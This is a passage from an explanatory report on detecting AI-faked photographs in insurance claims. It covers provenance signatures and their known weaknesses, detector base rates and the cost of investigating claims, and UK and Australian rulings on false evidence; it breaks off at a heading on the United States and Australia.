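*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" among the causes of a stripped record. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a C2PA record to eight social media platforms, and none of them preserved it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026 on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The four platforms labelled 61% of the files that carried standard AI signals, but they commonly removed the signals after upload. A platform may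 therefore read a record, show its own users a label and pass on the file without the record.

An insurer's upload form can also remove the record or make it invalid. If the form shrinks the photograph, the pixels no longer match the hash, even if the record survives. A driver could submit an unaltered photograph from a new Pixel, and it could still reach the claim file with no record, or with one that fails the check. An insurer that wants to use Content Credentials has to receive the original file and check it before its own systems make a smaller copy.

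### Nikon's revoked certificates and other failures

Nikon announced in August 2025 that an update would let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Within days, photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign an AI image. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, which means publicly declaring that they should no longer be trusted.

Revocation works only if checkers look for it, and C2PA's standard makes that optional, out of concern for privacy. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date Nikon's revocation to November 2025. They later ran the signed AI image through two conforming checkers. Adobe's reported the signature as valid, while another, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. (They put the gap at over six months, although less than six months separate November from the date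 on their paper, 23 April 2026.)

Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describe their work as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. It covers versions 2.2 to 2.4. Two of their findings concern the facts that a claims handler would most like to take from a record:

- **The date.** Somebody can replace the trusted timestamp on a signed picture. When the researchers did so, the checker displayed the new date without warning that it might not be original.
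- **The place.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the location in a part of the file that the hash does not cover. The researchers changed the location, and a conforming checker displayed the false one. C2PA allows such exclusions so that people can remove private details later.

Records can also start failing checks as they age. A picture that Arizona's Secretary of State signed in a pilot project passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA promises that pictures signed under the interim list will always be valid under the old rules, but an insurer can't assume that every checker will apply those rules. Since fraud cases can take years to reach court, an insurer should check a record when it arrives and save the result.

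In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan demonstrated a different problem on Android phones. A person with full control of the phone's software can get its secure chip to sign a picture that the camera never took. The false picture then carries a genuine signature, even though the secret key has not been exposed. Google recognised the flaw but decided not to fix it, because a real fix would mean redesigning much of the operating system. Adobe, which maintains the shared software behind many C2PA products, disclosed more than 100 vulnerabilities in that software in six months of 2026.

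Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for legal evidence and other high-stakes uses. Version 2.3 of C2PA and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Version 2.5 came out after their analysis.

For small insurance claims, I would expect—

at least while insurers accept unsigned photographs—these flaws to matter little. A claimant who has added a dent does not need to forge a signature if a file without one will do. The flaws would matter much more if insurers began to require signed photographs, or to pay signed claims with fewer checks.

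### Apple's signed negatives

Apple built its own system, Apple Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro, which it announced in September 2026. Apple (2026) argues that earlier systems sign a photograph only after software has processed it, so anyone who controls the software can alter the picture first. Buchanan's demonstration on Android exploited a weakness of this sort. In Apple's system, the camera's sensor signs the raw data before the rest of the phone receives it.

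Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the phone stores the signed data as a "digital negative". If the owner chooses to develop it, Apple's servers check the signatures, process the picture only enough to make it viewable, and sign the result. The owner then has an ordinary photograph to edit freely and a reference image of what the sensor captured. If the driver added a dent to a door in the ordinary photograph, the reference image would still show the door undamaged.

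The system also gives an earliest and latest possible time of capture. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple about every 15 minutes and another after each reference photograph. If the last timestamp before the picture is from 14:10 and the next is from 14:22, the driver took the picture between those times. A photograph whose latest possible time is on Friday can't show damage from a collision on Saturday. A phone without a signal collects the second timestamp later, so the interval may be much wider.

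To guard against forgeries, Apple's servers score each image on whether it has the characteristics expected of Apple's hardware, TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* reports. Apple can also revoke one image or every image from a sensor, according to the article. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether this analysis looks for photographs of screens.

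Few claimants can use the system so far. It works only with the main camera on the two Pro models, and the owner has to switch it on. According to MacRumors, it was not available in China at launch, and owners in the EU could view reference images but not take them. Apple designed it so that outsiders can't tell whether two reference images came from the same phone. This protects photographers in dangerous places, but it also prevents an insurer from using the signatures to link 20 suspicious claims to one phone.

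### Laws on marking AI images

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter the input. It would apply to a tool that adds a dent to a photograph of a car, but probably not to one that only brightens the photograph.

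The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply. A separate duty to disclose deepfakes applies to people who use AI professionally, but not to private individuals. A driver who submits a faked photograph of a dent may be committing fraud but would not usually breach Article 50.

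California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden provenance information in the images their systems generate and to offer a free tool for detecting it. An amendment in October 2025 moved the start date from January to August 2026 and added two later duties. From 2027, large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms must not knowingly strip provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones for sale in the state must embed such data by default, where technically feasible.

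The last duty could help insurers most, because honest claimants would start sending signed photographs without any extra steps. It will take years to have much effect, since people keep their old phones. An insurer's own upload form is not a platform under the Act, so an insurer could keep stripping the records from photographs sent through it.

### Content Credentials in insurance claims

Insurers have published little about checking Content Credentials. Some may check them without announcing it, and others have claimants take photographs inside the insurer's own app, a method that does not require C2PA. Much of the public argument for signed claim photographs comes from suppliers. Ibrahim (2026), an executive at Truepic, which sells image authentication, argues in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that AI now makes or influences decisions on car accident claims,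 among others, and that such systems need authentic and verifiable pictures. Ibrahim accepts, however, that the technology is not a "silver bullet" and will take time to spread.

An insurer could cheaply test how much the records would help. For a month, it could keep the original file of every photograph and count how many had a valid camera record, a record of an AI edit, an invalid record or no record. If 4% had a valid camera record, the other 96% would need the same scrutiny as before. The insurer could then inspect a random sample from each group to see whether false claims were rarer among claims with signed photographs.

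An insurer might offer faster payment to people who send signed photographs. This would be fairer than penalising people who don't, but it would also give fraudsters a reason to photograph fake images on a screen or stage damage, so the insurer would still have to inspect some of these claims.

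## What one warning says about one claim

When a detector flags a photograph of a dented door, the claims handler wants to know how likely the photograph is to be fake. For that, the handler needs the share of flagged photographs that are fake, which depends on the detection rate, how common fakes are, and how many honest claims the detector flags by mistake.

### An illustrative example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An insurer receives 100,000 claims, and 1% of them contain a fake image. Its detector catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims.

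| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims with a fake image | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

About 14% of the flagged claims (800 of 5,750) are fake, so the detector flags roughly six honest claims for every fake one. A warning raises the chance that a claim is fake from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7. A pass lowers it to about 1 in 470, but the detector misses 200 fakes.

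If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flagged claims that are fake is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The calculation is easier with odds. Before the check, the odds of a fake are 1 to 99. The detector is 16 times as likely to flag a fake as an honest claim (80% against 5%), so a warning multiplies the odds by 16, to 16 to 99.

### How common fakes are

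This table changes one or two of the numbers at a time.

| Base rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are fake |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
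| 1% | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 99 | 89% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 99 | 75% |

At a base rate of 10%, about 64% of the same detector's warnings are correct. At 50%, a common proportion in laboratory tests, about 94% are correct. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) does the same calculation for AI-written essays and finds that changing only the base rate raises the share of correct warnings from about 16% to 95%. If a supplier reports that 94% of its detector's warnings were correct, the figure may therefore reflect the base rate in the test collection more than the quality of the detector.

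The relevant base rate for a single claim is the share of similar claims that have fake photographs, which may be far from the insurer's average. In Allianz's flooded-kitchen case, staff had found false invoices before anyone analysed the photograph. If half of all claims with a false invoice also had a fake photograph, a warning from this detector would mean a 94% chance of a fake. If a garage had already inspected the dented door and confirmed the damage, the chance of a fake would still be low after the same warning.

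Few insurers know their base rate, but they can measure the share of correct warnings without it by investigating a random sample of flagged claims and counting the fakes. The detection rate is harder to measure, because insurers typically investigate only the claims their rules flag, as *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) explains. An insurer that used only records of those investigations to judge the detector in the example would think it caught every fake, because the fakes it missed would not have been investigated.

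### Fewer false alarms, fewer fakes caught

If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest claims and still caught 80% of fakes, about 89% of its warnings would be right. False alarms matter so much because there are 99 honest claims for every fake. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate was also the limiting factor for software that watches for computer break-ins.

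Two detectors can be equally accurate in a test but differ greatly in how often their warnings are correct. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared a single detector with a program that combined five scores, using 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces. Both were right 94.7% of the time, but the single detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of the real faces, while the combined program flagged 6.6%. If 1% of the photographs an insurer checked were generated, about 57% of the single detector's warnings would be correct, compared with 13% of the combined program's.

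Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate, but it also lets more fakes through because the scores of real and fake pictures overlap. In the last row of the table, the stricter threshold cuts the detection rate to 30%. Three-quarters of the warnings are correct, but the detector misses 700 fakes. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better detector or better evidence.

The detector LASTED caught only 12% of the hardest fakes in the September benchmark, but Gushchin and colleagues found that it flagged fewer than 0.05% of real images. Among the 100,000 claims, it would flag 120 fakes, miss the other 880, and flag fewer than 50 honest claims. More than 70% of its warnings would therefore be correct.

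Catching 80% of fakes with a 5% false alarm rate is good by the standard of some recent tests. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a test of general-purpose AI models on AI-made visual misinformation, reports that at the same false alarm rate the best model caught about 70% of the fakes and most of the others caught under 30%. If a detector caught 30% of the fakes at that rate, only about 6% of the flagged claims in the example would be fake.

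A detector's false alarm rate can also be higher in practice than in laboratory tests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text whose threshold gave 1% false alarms on benchmark text. The detector flagged 4.5% of the English web pages used as a control and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, though a few of those pages may have contained AI text. If an image detector's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 4.5%, the share of warnings that are correct in the example would fall from 45% to 15%.

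### Adding a specialist's review

Suppose the insurer sends every flagged claim to a specialist, who compares the photograph with the repair estimate and the claimant's other pictures. The specialist correctly confirms 400 of the 800 flagged fakes (50%) and wrongly confirms about 25 of the 4,950 flagged honest claims (0.5%). About 94% of the claims that fail both checks are therefore fake, but the insurer has caught only 400 of the original 1,000 fakes.

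The specialist's verdict multiplies the odds of 16 to 99 by 100 (50% divided by 0.5%), which gives about 16 to 1. This calculation assumes that the detector and the specialist err independently. Among honest claims, the specialist must be no more likely to make a mistake when the detector has raised a false alarm. Among fakes, the specialist must be as good at recognising those the detector flagged as those it missed.

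The first condition fails if the detector and the specialist both react to the same harmless feature. An honest driver may have sharpened a dark photograph with an AI tool, which sets off the detector and makes the bodywork look oddly smooth to the specialist. A specialist who knows the detector's score may also look harder for faults and find some.

Failing both checks can be much weaker evidence of a fake if the checks are wrong about the same honest claims. If the specialist reviewed all 99,000 honest claims, a 0.5% error rate would mean 495 mistakes. Suppose all 495 are among the 4,950 honest claims that the detector flags. The specialist's overall error rate is unchanged, but 400 fakes and 495 honest claims now fail both checks, so the share that are fake drops from 94% to 45%.

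### Measured agreement between detectors

Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested the effect of requiring detectors to agree. Ali ran three downloadable detectors on 2,000 pictures made with GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr by early 2014. The last column shows the results applied to claims with a base rate of 1%.

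| Rule for flagging a picture | Fakes flagged | Real photographs flagged | Share of flagged claims that would be fake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one detector flags it | 95.7% | 20.7% | 4% |
| At least two flag it | 69.5% | 1.7% | 30% |
| All three flag it | 6.5% | 0% | 27% or more |

Requiring two detectors to agree removed most of the false alarms and kept more than two-thirds of the detections. But the detectors' errors were not fully independent. At least two detectors flagged 33 of the real photographs, compared with about 19 expected from their separate false alarm rates if their errors were independent. Ali did not test whether a single detector with a stricter threshold would have done as well.

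No false alarm came from all three detectors, but Ali calculated that the true rate of such false alarms could still be as high as 0.18%. At that rate, the detectors would wrongly flag about 180 of the 99,000 honest claims, compared with 65 detected fakes.

An insurer could instead use two detectors and flag a picture if either one does, to miss fewer fakes. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WildAIGC-Bench* on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs. Adding a conventional detector to a general-purpose AI model typically raised both the detection rate and the false alarm rate by about 9 percentage points. Among the 100,000 claims, that would catch roughly 90 more fakes and flag roughly 8,900 more honest claims.

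Even many detectors can all miss the same fakes. Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors and AI models, and 37% of the fakes were each missed by at least three-quarters of them. One of the pictures resembles a false insurance document. Somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted the edited version as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 both flagged the edited picture and accepted the original.

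Detectors of the same design are especially likely to fail together. Three of the five scores in Singh and colleagues' program came from versions of one detector, which all prepared images in the same way. When the researchers submitted a single-pixel image, these three and one other produced no score. The remaining detector rated the image almost certainly real, yet the program reported a 99.85% chance that it was AI-made, because nobody had trained the program to handle missing scores. Singh and colleagues recommend giving no verdict unless at least two different designs have produced a score. A garage's inspection would give an insurer even more independent evidence, since it doesn't rely on the picture.

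### When an investigation pays

Suppose an investigation costs £150, always finds the truth and stops a £1,000 payment if the claim is false. It pays for itself when the chance of fraud is above 150/1,000, or 15%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general rule behind this calculation, that an automated system should choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

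About 14% of the claims that the detector flagged are fakes, just below the 15% needed for investigations to break even. Investigating all 5,750 would cost £862,500 and save £800,000. Investigating only the 425 that the specialist also confirmed would cost about £64,000 and save £400,000, before paying the specialist. The other flagged claims still contain 400 fakes, but these make up only 7.5% of the group, so investigating them would lose money. If asking for the original file costs £5 and exposes the fakes just as well, it saves money in any group where more than 0.5% of claims are fakes. That includes both groups of flagged claims, but not the claims that passed the detector.

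The threshold rises if investigators miss some fakes, as it does for exaggerated losses. It also rises if the insurer counts the delay to honest claimants, who may be waiting for a car they need for work. If a delay costs an honest claimant £50, the break-even chance is (150 + 50) / (1,000 + 50), or about 19%. The delays would cost the 4,950 honest claimants whom the detector flagged nearly £250,000 in total, none of which would appear in the insurer's accounts.

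Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, applied similar reasoning to theft and collision claims at a large European motor insurer. An investigation cost €280 and the average claim €1,284, so an investigation broke even when the chance of fraud was about 22%. They estimated that 8% of claims were fraudulent and scored each claim on 13 warning signs. Under the cheapest policy, the insurer would investigate 67% of the fraudulent claims and 4% of the honest ones. About 58% of those investigations would find fraud, and the policy would save about €21 million of the €51 million the insurer was losing. In these figures, the researchers left out any harm to honest claimants from delays and assumed that investigators are never wrong.

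They also leave out deterrence, which moves the threshold the other way. Dionne and colleagues show that an insurer should investigate some claims at a loss, because the prospect of an investigation discourages other people from cheating. They conclude that an insurer should not run its investigation unit as a profit centre, since the unit would then stop investigating those claims.

### Why refusing needs a higher threshold

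An investigation that finds nothing takes up some of an honest claimant's time. A wrongful refusal deprives them of the payment, and an accusation of fraud can also make it hard for them to buy insurance elsewhere. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes that a detector's score may be enough to prioritise a review yet "far too weak for a public accusation". If the insurer in the example refused every claim that its detector flagged, it would turn away 4,950 honest people and stop 800 fakes.

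Suppose that wrongly refusing a claim as fraudulent does £20,000 of harm, counting the harm to the claimant and the cost of the dispute. If the insurer could only pay or refuse, refusing would be the better choice above a 95% chance of fraud (20,000/21,000). But it can also investigate for £150. Refusing without an investigation is cheaper only if the chance that the claimant is honest, multiplied by £20,000, comes to less than £150. The chance of fraud would have to exceed 99.25%. (A court would apply its own standard of proof, whatever these sums say.)

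The claims that failed both checks do not reach that level. About 94% of the 425 claimants are dishonest, which leaves about 25 who are honest. Refusing all 425 claims outright would cause an average expected harm of almost £1,200 per claim, about eight times the cost of an investigation.

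## Disputed claims and the burden of proof

A British customer whose insurer refuses a claim as fraudulent can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. The ombudsman's decision binds the insurer if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court (Soyer, 2018, *Lies, Collateral Lies and Insurance Claims*). The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) does similar work.

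No published British or Australian ruling appears to deal with an insurer's allegation that a claimant used an AI-generated or AI-edited image, though one may exist among the many decisions that get no press coverage. For now, rulings about altered paperwork, reused images and photographs with the wrong date are the best guide to how such a dispute would go.

### What each side has to prove

The claimant has to show a loss that the policy covers. An insurer that alleges fraud has to prove that it is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5889886*, the ombudsman wrote that this standard applies even though fraud is a serious allegation. The insurer must show that the claimant was intentionally dishonest, by the standards of ordinary reasonable people, to get something they were not entitled to. A detector's score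 is evidence only that a picture is false, so the insurer also needs evidence of what the claimant knew and wanted.

Courts apply the same standard of proof but expect strong evidence of fraud. In the High Court judgment *Malhotra Leisure Limited v Aviva Insurance Limited* (Cooper, 2025), Aviva alleged that the owners of a Newcastle hotel had deliberately flooded it from a water tank during the 2020 lockdown. One of the owners' main witnesses was evasive and changed his account, and the chairman admitted he had been willing to mislead a bank to save £1,000. Aviva still lost, because a faulty valve and two partial blockages remained a plausible cause. *Fraudulent insurance claim under consideration*, a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the principle that evidence of fraud must be strong enough to rule out any other plausible explanation.

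The detector's warning in the earlier example falls far short of this standard. The photograph also failed the specialist's check, which made a fake far more likely than not, but a judge would still want to know whether this claimant had a believable innocent explanation.

Proving fraud to an ombudsman has its own difficulties. HSF Kramer's *Ombudsman determinations fraud and nemesis* (2015) notes that there is generally no hearing, and that the insurer cannot cross-examine the claimant or force them to hand over all their documents. Insurers still win some cases, usually when they have more than one piece of evidence.

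### Photographs with the wrong date

U K Insurance refused a claim for a stolen laptop because the metadata of two photographs dated them after the reported theft. The claimant said that this was the date he had uploaded them, that his phone showed a date several months earlier, and that he had taken them for a repair. When the insurer asked him to send the photographs again, he sent screenshots.

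In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3332271*, from 2022, the service's investigator sided with U K Insurance, but the ombudsman disagreed, calling the metadata of two photos "a very narrow basis" for a finding of fraud. The dates justified further investigation, but metadata can be wrong because of a phone's settings, a download from the cloud or deliberate changes. U K Insurance replied that nothing pointed to a cloud download and that the photos also contained location data, but the ombudsman did not change her mind. The insurer does not seem to have looked for the repairer, whose records might have settled the question.

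The ombudsman ordered U K Insurance to remove the fraud marker and pay £300. She did not find that the claim was genuine. She also did not order the insurer to reconsider the claim, because the couple no longer wanted it paid.

Lloyds Bank General Insurance started with almost the same evidence and won. Its customer reported a burglary on 13 August 2024 and later sent a photo of what he said was a stolen fishing reel. The metadata dated the photo to 19 August. Before revealing this, Lloyds questioned him at home, by phone and by email. He said that the photo was four or five months old, that it showed the stolen reel and that he owned no other fishing equipment. When Lloyds told him the date, he said the photo showed a similar reel in his collection.

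In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5752142*, the claimant's new explanation accepted the later date and contradicted his earlier answers, so the insurer no longer depended on the metadata. He blamed language difficulties and medication, but the ombudsman found that he had had several chances to correct the mistake.

The Australian case shows how other records can expose false metadata. According to Insurance News' *Out of time*, a driver contacted the insurer Youi at 8.47am to buy a policy, which took effect at about 9.15am. He then claimed for a collision and sent photographs stamped 9.38am and 9.40am. The other driver's photographs were stamped 8.41am and 8.53am. The same unrelated silver car was in the background of both sets, which suggested that the drivers had taken them at about the same time and that at least one set of timestamps was wrong.

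A tow-truck driver's pictures, stamped 9.21am, matched the other driver's account. The claimant also sent a towing form with an altered pick-up time. Instead of his original pictures, he supplied a screenshot and then a photo of a computer screen. AFCA concluded that he had probably changed the metadata, because he was the one with a motive. If Youi had checked only the photographs he sent, their times would have supported his claim.

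### Retyped quotes, altered invoices and reused pictures

A woman whose flat had flooded sent Protector Insurance a builder's quotes for her kitchen and sink. She had retyped them in a word processor because, she said, the originals did not display properly. Protector paid for the flooring but refused the rest, arguing that she had created false documents. She supplied the builder's contact details and screenshots of their messages, but there was no sign that Protector had tried to contact the builder.

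In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5955441*, from 2026, the insurer Protector did not seem to dispute that the prices and the work were the same as in the originals. The ombudsman therefore found no attempt to gain anything. She told Protector to reconsider the claim, remove any fraud markers and pay £500.

More claimants may soon send documents like these. Hughes (2026), in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, argues that insurers and technology providers both have a role as consumers turn to generative AI for help with claims. A claimant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a builder's quote would produce the same kind of retyped document, and the chatbot might also change a figure without the claimant noticing.

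Aioi Nissay Dowa paid a customer £8,003 for her car, its market value less a £150 excess. She wanted more and sent a handwritten invoice for £8,995, on which the total appeared to have been altered. Aioi contacted the garage named on the invoice, which said that she had paid £7,650. Her bank records showed £7,640, and she said the other £10 had been deducted for fuel. She said that she had also paid £1,345 in cash, but could not prove it. The ombudsman service's investigator found the car advertised for £7,882.

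In *DRN-5724096*, the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld Aioi's decision to use its fraud term, which allowed Aioi to seek the return of the whole £8,003, although the invoice could have gained the complainant at most £842. The ombudsman also rejected her complaint that Aioi should not have contacted the garage without her consent.

Reused evidence can have an innocent explanation too. After a burglary, a family claimed for 24 pieces of jewellery worth more than £14,000. Their insurer, Intact, found that somebody else had used one of the receipts, for a £250 pendant, in a claim five years earlier. The mother said she had bought two pendants, given her daughter-in-law a copy of the receipt to use in that earlier claim, and since forgotten about it. The ombudsman thought a mistake was equally possible, so Intact had not shown that fraud was more likely than not.

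She also reasoned that it would have made no sense to risk the whole claim for £250. This is weaker evidence of honesty than it sounds, since Aioi's customer had risked £8,003 for £842. People may not know that a small lie can lose them the whole claim, or may not expect anyone to check.

ERGO had a stronger case against a customer who made three claims for water damage between July 2024 and February 2025. It found that photographs of trainers, a patch of mould and a leather jacket matched pictures from claims to a previous insurer. The customer said that she had replaced the trainers, that the mould had come back in the same place and that she had sent the jacket photo by mistake.

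In *DRN-6215321* (2026), the Financial Ombudsman Service found that the overall weight of the evidence justified refusing all three of a policyholder's claims and cancelling her policy. Her receipts were for other shoes, and the ombudsman did not believe that new mould had grown in exactly the same shape as before. The jacket photo could have been a genuine mistake, since she seemed to have another jacket. But many of the clothes appeared to have ink stains, an earlier claim had involved leaking printer ink, and she had no report from anyone who had inspected the leaks.

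### What separated the wins from the losses

| Disputed evidence | First warning | What else the insurer had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of a stolen laptop | Dated after the theft | Location data, but nothing to disprove his explanation | Insurer lost, paid £300 |
| Photo of a stolen fishing reel | Dated after the theft | Repeated statements that he later contradicted | Insurer won |
| Photos of an Australian collision | Times differed from the other driver's | Purchase records, tow-truck photos, the silver car, an altered form | Insurer won |
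| Kitchen and sink quotes | Retyped | No sign that anyone had asked the builder | Insurer lost, paid £500 |
| Car invoice | Altered total | The garage's figures and bank records | Insurer won |
| Jewellery receipt | Used in another claim | No evidence of intent | Insurer lost, paid £200 |
| Trainers, mould and jacket | Pictures matched earlier claims | Stains that looked like ink, the wrong receipts, no repair report | Insurer won |

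All seven insurers had good reason to ask questions. Those that won had tested the claimant's explanation and found that it conflicted with other evidence, often a record the claimant did not control, while those that lost had mostly treated the first warning as proof. Seven disputes are a small and unrepresentative sample, and ombudsmen decide each case on its own facts. When U K Insurance cited other decisions in the laptop dispute, the ombudsman replied that those cases involved different circumstances.

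A detector's warning about a photograph of a dented door would probably be treated like the laptop metadata. It would justify asking the driver for the original file, but the driver might reply that an AI tool had only brightened a dark picture. If the original showed no dent, or a garage found none, the insurer would have the kind of evidence that won the other cases. It would also help to ask the driver how the picture was made before revealing the detector's result, as Lloyds did with the date.

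### Refusing a claim without alleging fraud

An insurer that doubts a photograph can ask for other evidence without accusing the claimant of fraud. Admiral had already paid one customer for a pair of earbuds when he claimed for them again. The damage in the new photographs was more extreme, but in places nearly identical to the damage in the first claim. He said the earbuds had been repaired after the first claim and the same dog had chewed them again. When Admiral asked for proof of the repair, he said he had paid in cash and could not remember the shop.

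Admiral refused the claim because the claimant had not validated it, and the policy allowed Admiral to refuse on that basis. In *DRN-5906603*, the Financial Ombudsman Service found the refusal reasonable without making a finding of fraud. Admiral did not have to pay even for the damage that was new.

AFCA accepted a similar compromise in a dispute over a crashed Audi. Insurance News' *AFCA lets insurer put brake on claim, but overturns fraud finding* reports that the insurer, QBE, had not proved fraud but could pause the claim until the policyholder provided more information. This approach suits doubtful images because the claimant can still produce better evidence and does not acquire a fraud marker in the meantime. However, insurers could also use it to refuse honest claims without proving anything. The ombudsman in the earbuds case checked that Admiral's questions were proportionate, but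 such checks give some protection only to people who complain.

### A real loss with exaggerated damage

Suppose a driver uses AI to enlarge a real dent in a photograph, raising the repair estimate from £400 to £600. In English law the driver can lose the whole £600. Under section 12 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer is not liable to pay a fraudulent claim and can recover anything it has already paid on it. The insurer can also end the policy from the time of the fraudulent act and keep the premiums.

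The Act does not define fraud, so courts still rely on earlier case law, which treats a dishonestly exaggerated claim as fraudulent. The official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* (2015) give the example of someone who makes a genuine claim in January and adds a fabricated item in March. The insurer can refuse to cover losses that occur after the fraudulent act in March, but remains liable for a separate loss in February.

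Losing the genuine part seems harsh, but it is the reason that exaggeration carries a risk. If insurers always paid the true £400, the driver could send the altered photograph and, at worst, receive the same amount as an honest claimant. If the driver loses everything when caught, exaggerating pays on average only while the chance of being caught is below one in three. (At exactly one in three, the driver receives £600 two-thirds of the time, which averages £400. This ignores prosecution and fraud markers.)

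Section 12 covers fraud by the insured, not by a third party. If another driver exaggerates damage in a claim against the policyholder, the policyholder does not lose their cover.

### A valid claim with a false photograph

The harder case is a claimant who is owed the full amount but supports the claim with false evidence. Suppose a driver has a dented bumper repaired before thinking to photograph it, then uses an AI tool to generate a photo of the same dent. The garage's records confirm the damage and the price of the repair.

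The leading decision on such collateral lies is the UK Supreme Court's *Versloot Dredging BV and anr v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016). Water had flooded a ship's engine room, and the owners claimed about €3.2 million. They told the insurers' solicitors that the crew had reported hearing an alarm at noon but could not investigate because the ship was rolling in heavy weather. The crew had made no such report. The owners' manager wanted an explanation that did not blame the company's managers ashore, because such blame might have given the insurers a defence.

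The trial judge found that the policy covered the flood whether or not the alarm had sounded, but ruled, with regret, that the lie forfeited the whole claim. The Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by four to one.

Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that the insurers had owed the money since the flood, so the lie gained the owners nothing they were not already entitled to. In his view, whether a lie matters should depend on the true facts as the court finds them. He considered forfeiture "disproportionately harsh", and noted that the old rule had never applied to lies told after a lawsuit had begun, when people have the most reason to embellish. Lord Hughes called forfeiture "too large a sledgehammer for the nut involved". A liar still risks prosecution, legal costs, losing their insurance and not being believed about the rest of the claim.

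Lord Mance, the dissenter, thought a lie should defeat a claim if it would have significantly improved the claimant's prospects at the time it was told. People may lie because they are not sure that their claim is good, and a later finding that it was good does not change what they were trying to do. The facts give this argument some force, since the manager was trying to hide a possible defence and could not have known that it would prove irrelevant. The Court of Appeal had also noted that a lie can harm insurers by leading them to drop useful enquiries or pursue useless ones.

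The dispute is partly about deterrence. Addleshaw Goddard's *The Supreme Court rules on fraudulent devices in insurance claims*, a law firm's commentary, says the majority cared more about justice than about deterring fraud. Soyer doubts that the old rule deterred many people, because the public probably does not know how the law defines insurance fraud. That seems likely for a motorist who has lost a receipt, but less so for a shipping company with lawyers.

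The Financial Ombudsman Service had already taken a similar view. Soyer describes a case in which a loss adjuster insisted on a receipt for every item stolen from a van, and the claimant had a friend falsify one. The service treated this as "immaterial fraud" and asked the insurer to pay, because the theft and the loss were real.

A lie is not collateral if it hides a reason not to pay. Soyer gives the example of a claimant who backdates a loss that happened the day after the policy expired. The Australian driver's altered times were a lie of this kind, because the collision was real but he had no insurance when it happened. If the recreated dent were larger than the real one, the claim would be exaggerated and the driver could lose all of it.

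An insurer usually discovers a false picture before it knows whether the claim is valid. The driver with the recreated dent would still have to prove the damage, to an insurer that now has good reason to doubt everything else in the file. Without the garage's records, the driver might well fail.

### Policy terms on false evidence

An insurer can write a stricter rule into its policy. Aviva's policy in the hotel case allowed it to refuse a claim "supported by a false statement" or by fraudulent evidence, and Cooper accepted that such terms can go further than the ordinary law. But he thought that, unless the wording is very clear, they cover a lie only if it relates directly to the claim, the claimant intends it to improve their prospects, and it is capable of improving them significantly. These comments did not decide the case, according to HSF Kramer, so it is unclear whether later judges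 will follow them.

The recreated dent could meet all three conditions if the insurer would not have paid without a photograph, but a false picture of damage that a garage had already confirmed might not meet them all. Policy wording also varies between insurers. Aioi's applies to any document that the customer knows to be "forged or false in any respect", while Protector's refers only to a claim that is false or fraudulent.

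The hotel had a commercial policy, but consumers have extra protection under section 15 of the 2015 Act. That section cancels terms that leave them worse off than the Act's own rules on fraudulent claims. A term that punishes collateral lies may therefore be difficult to enforce against an ordinary motorist.

### The United States and Australia

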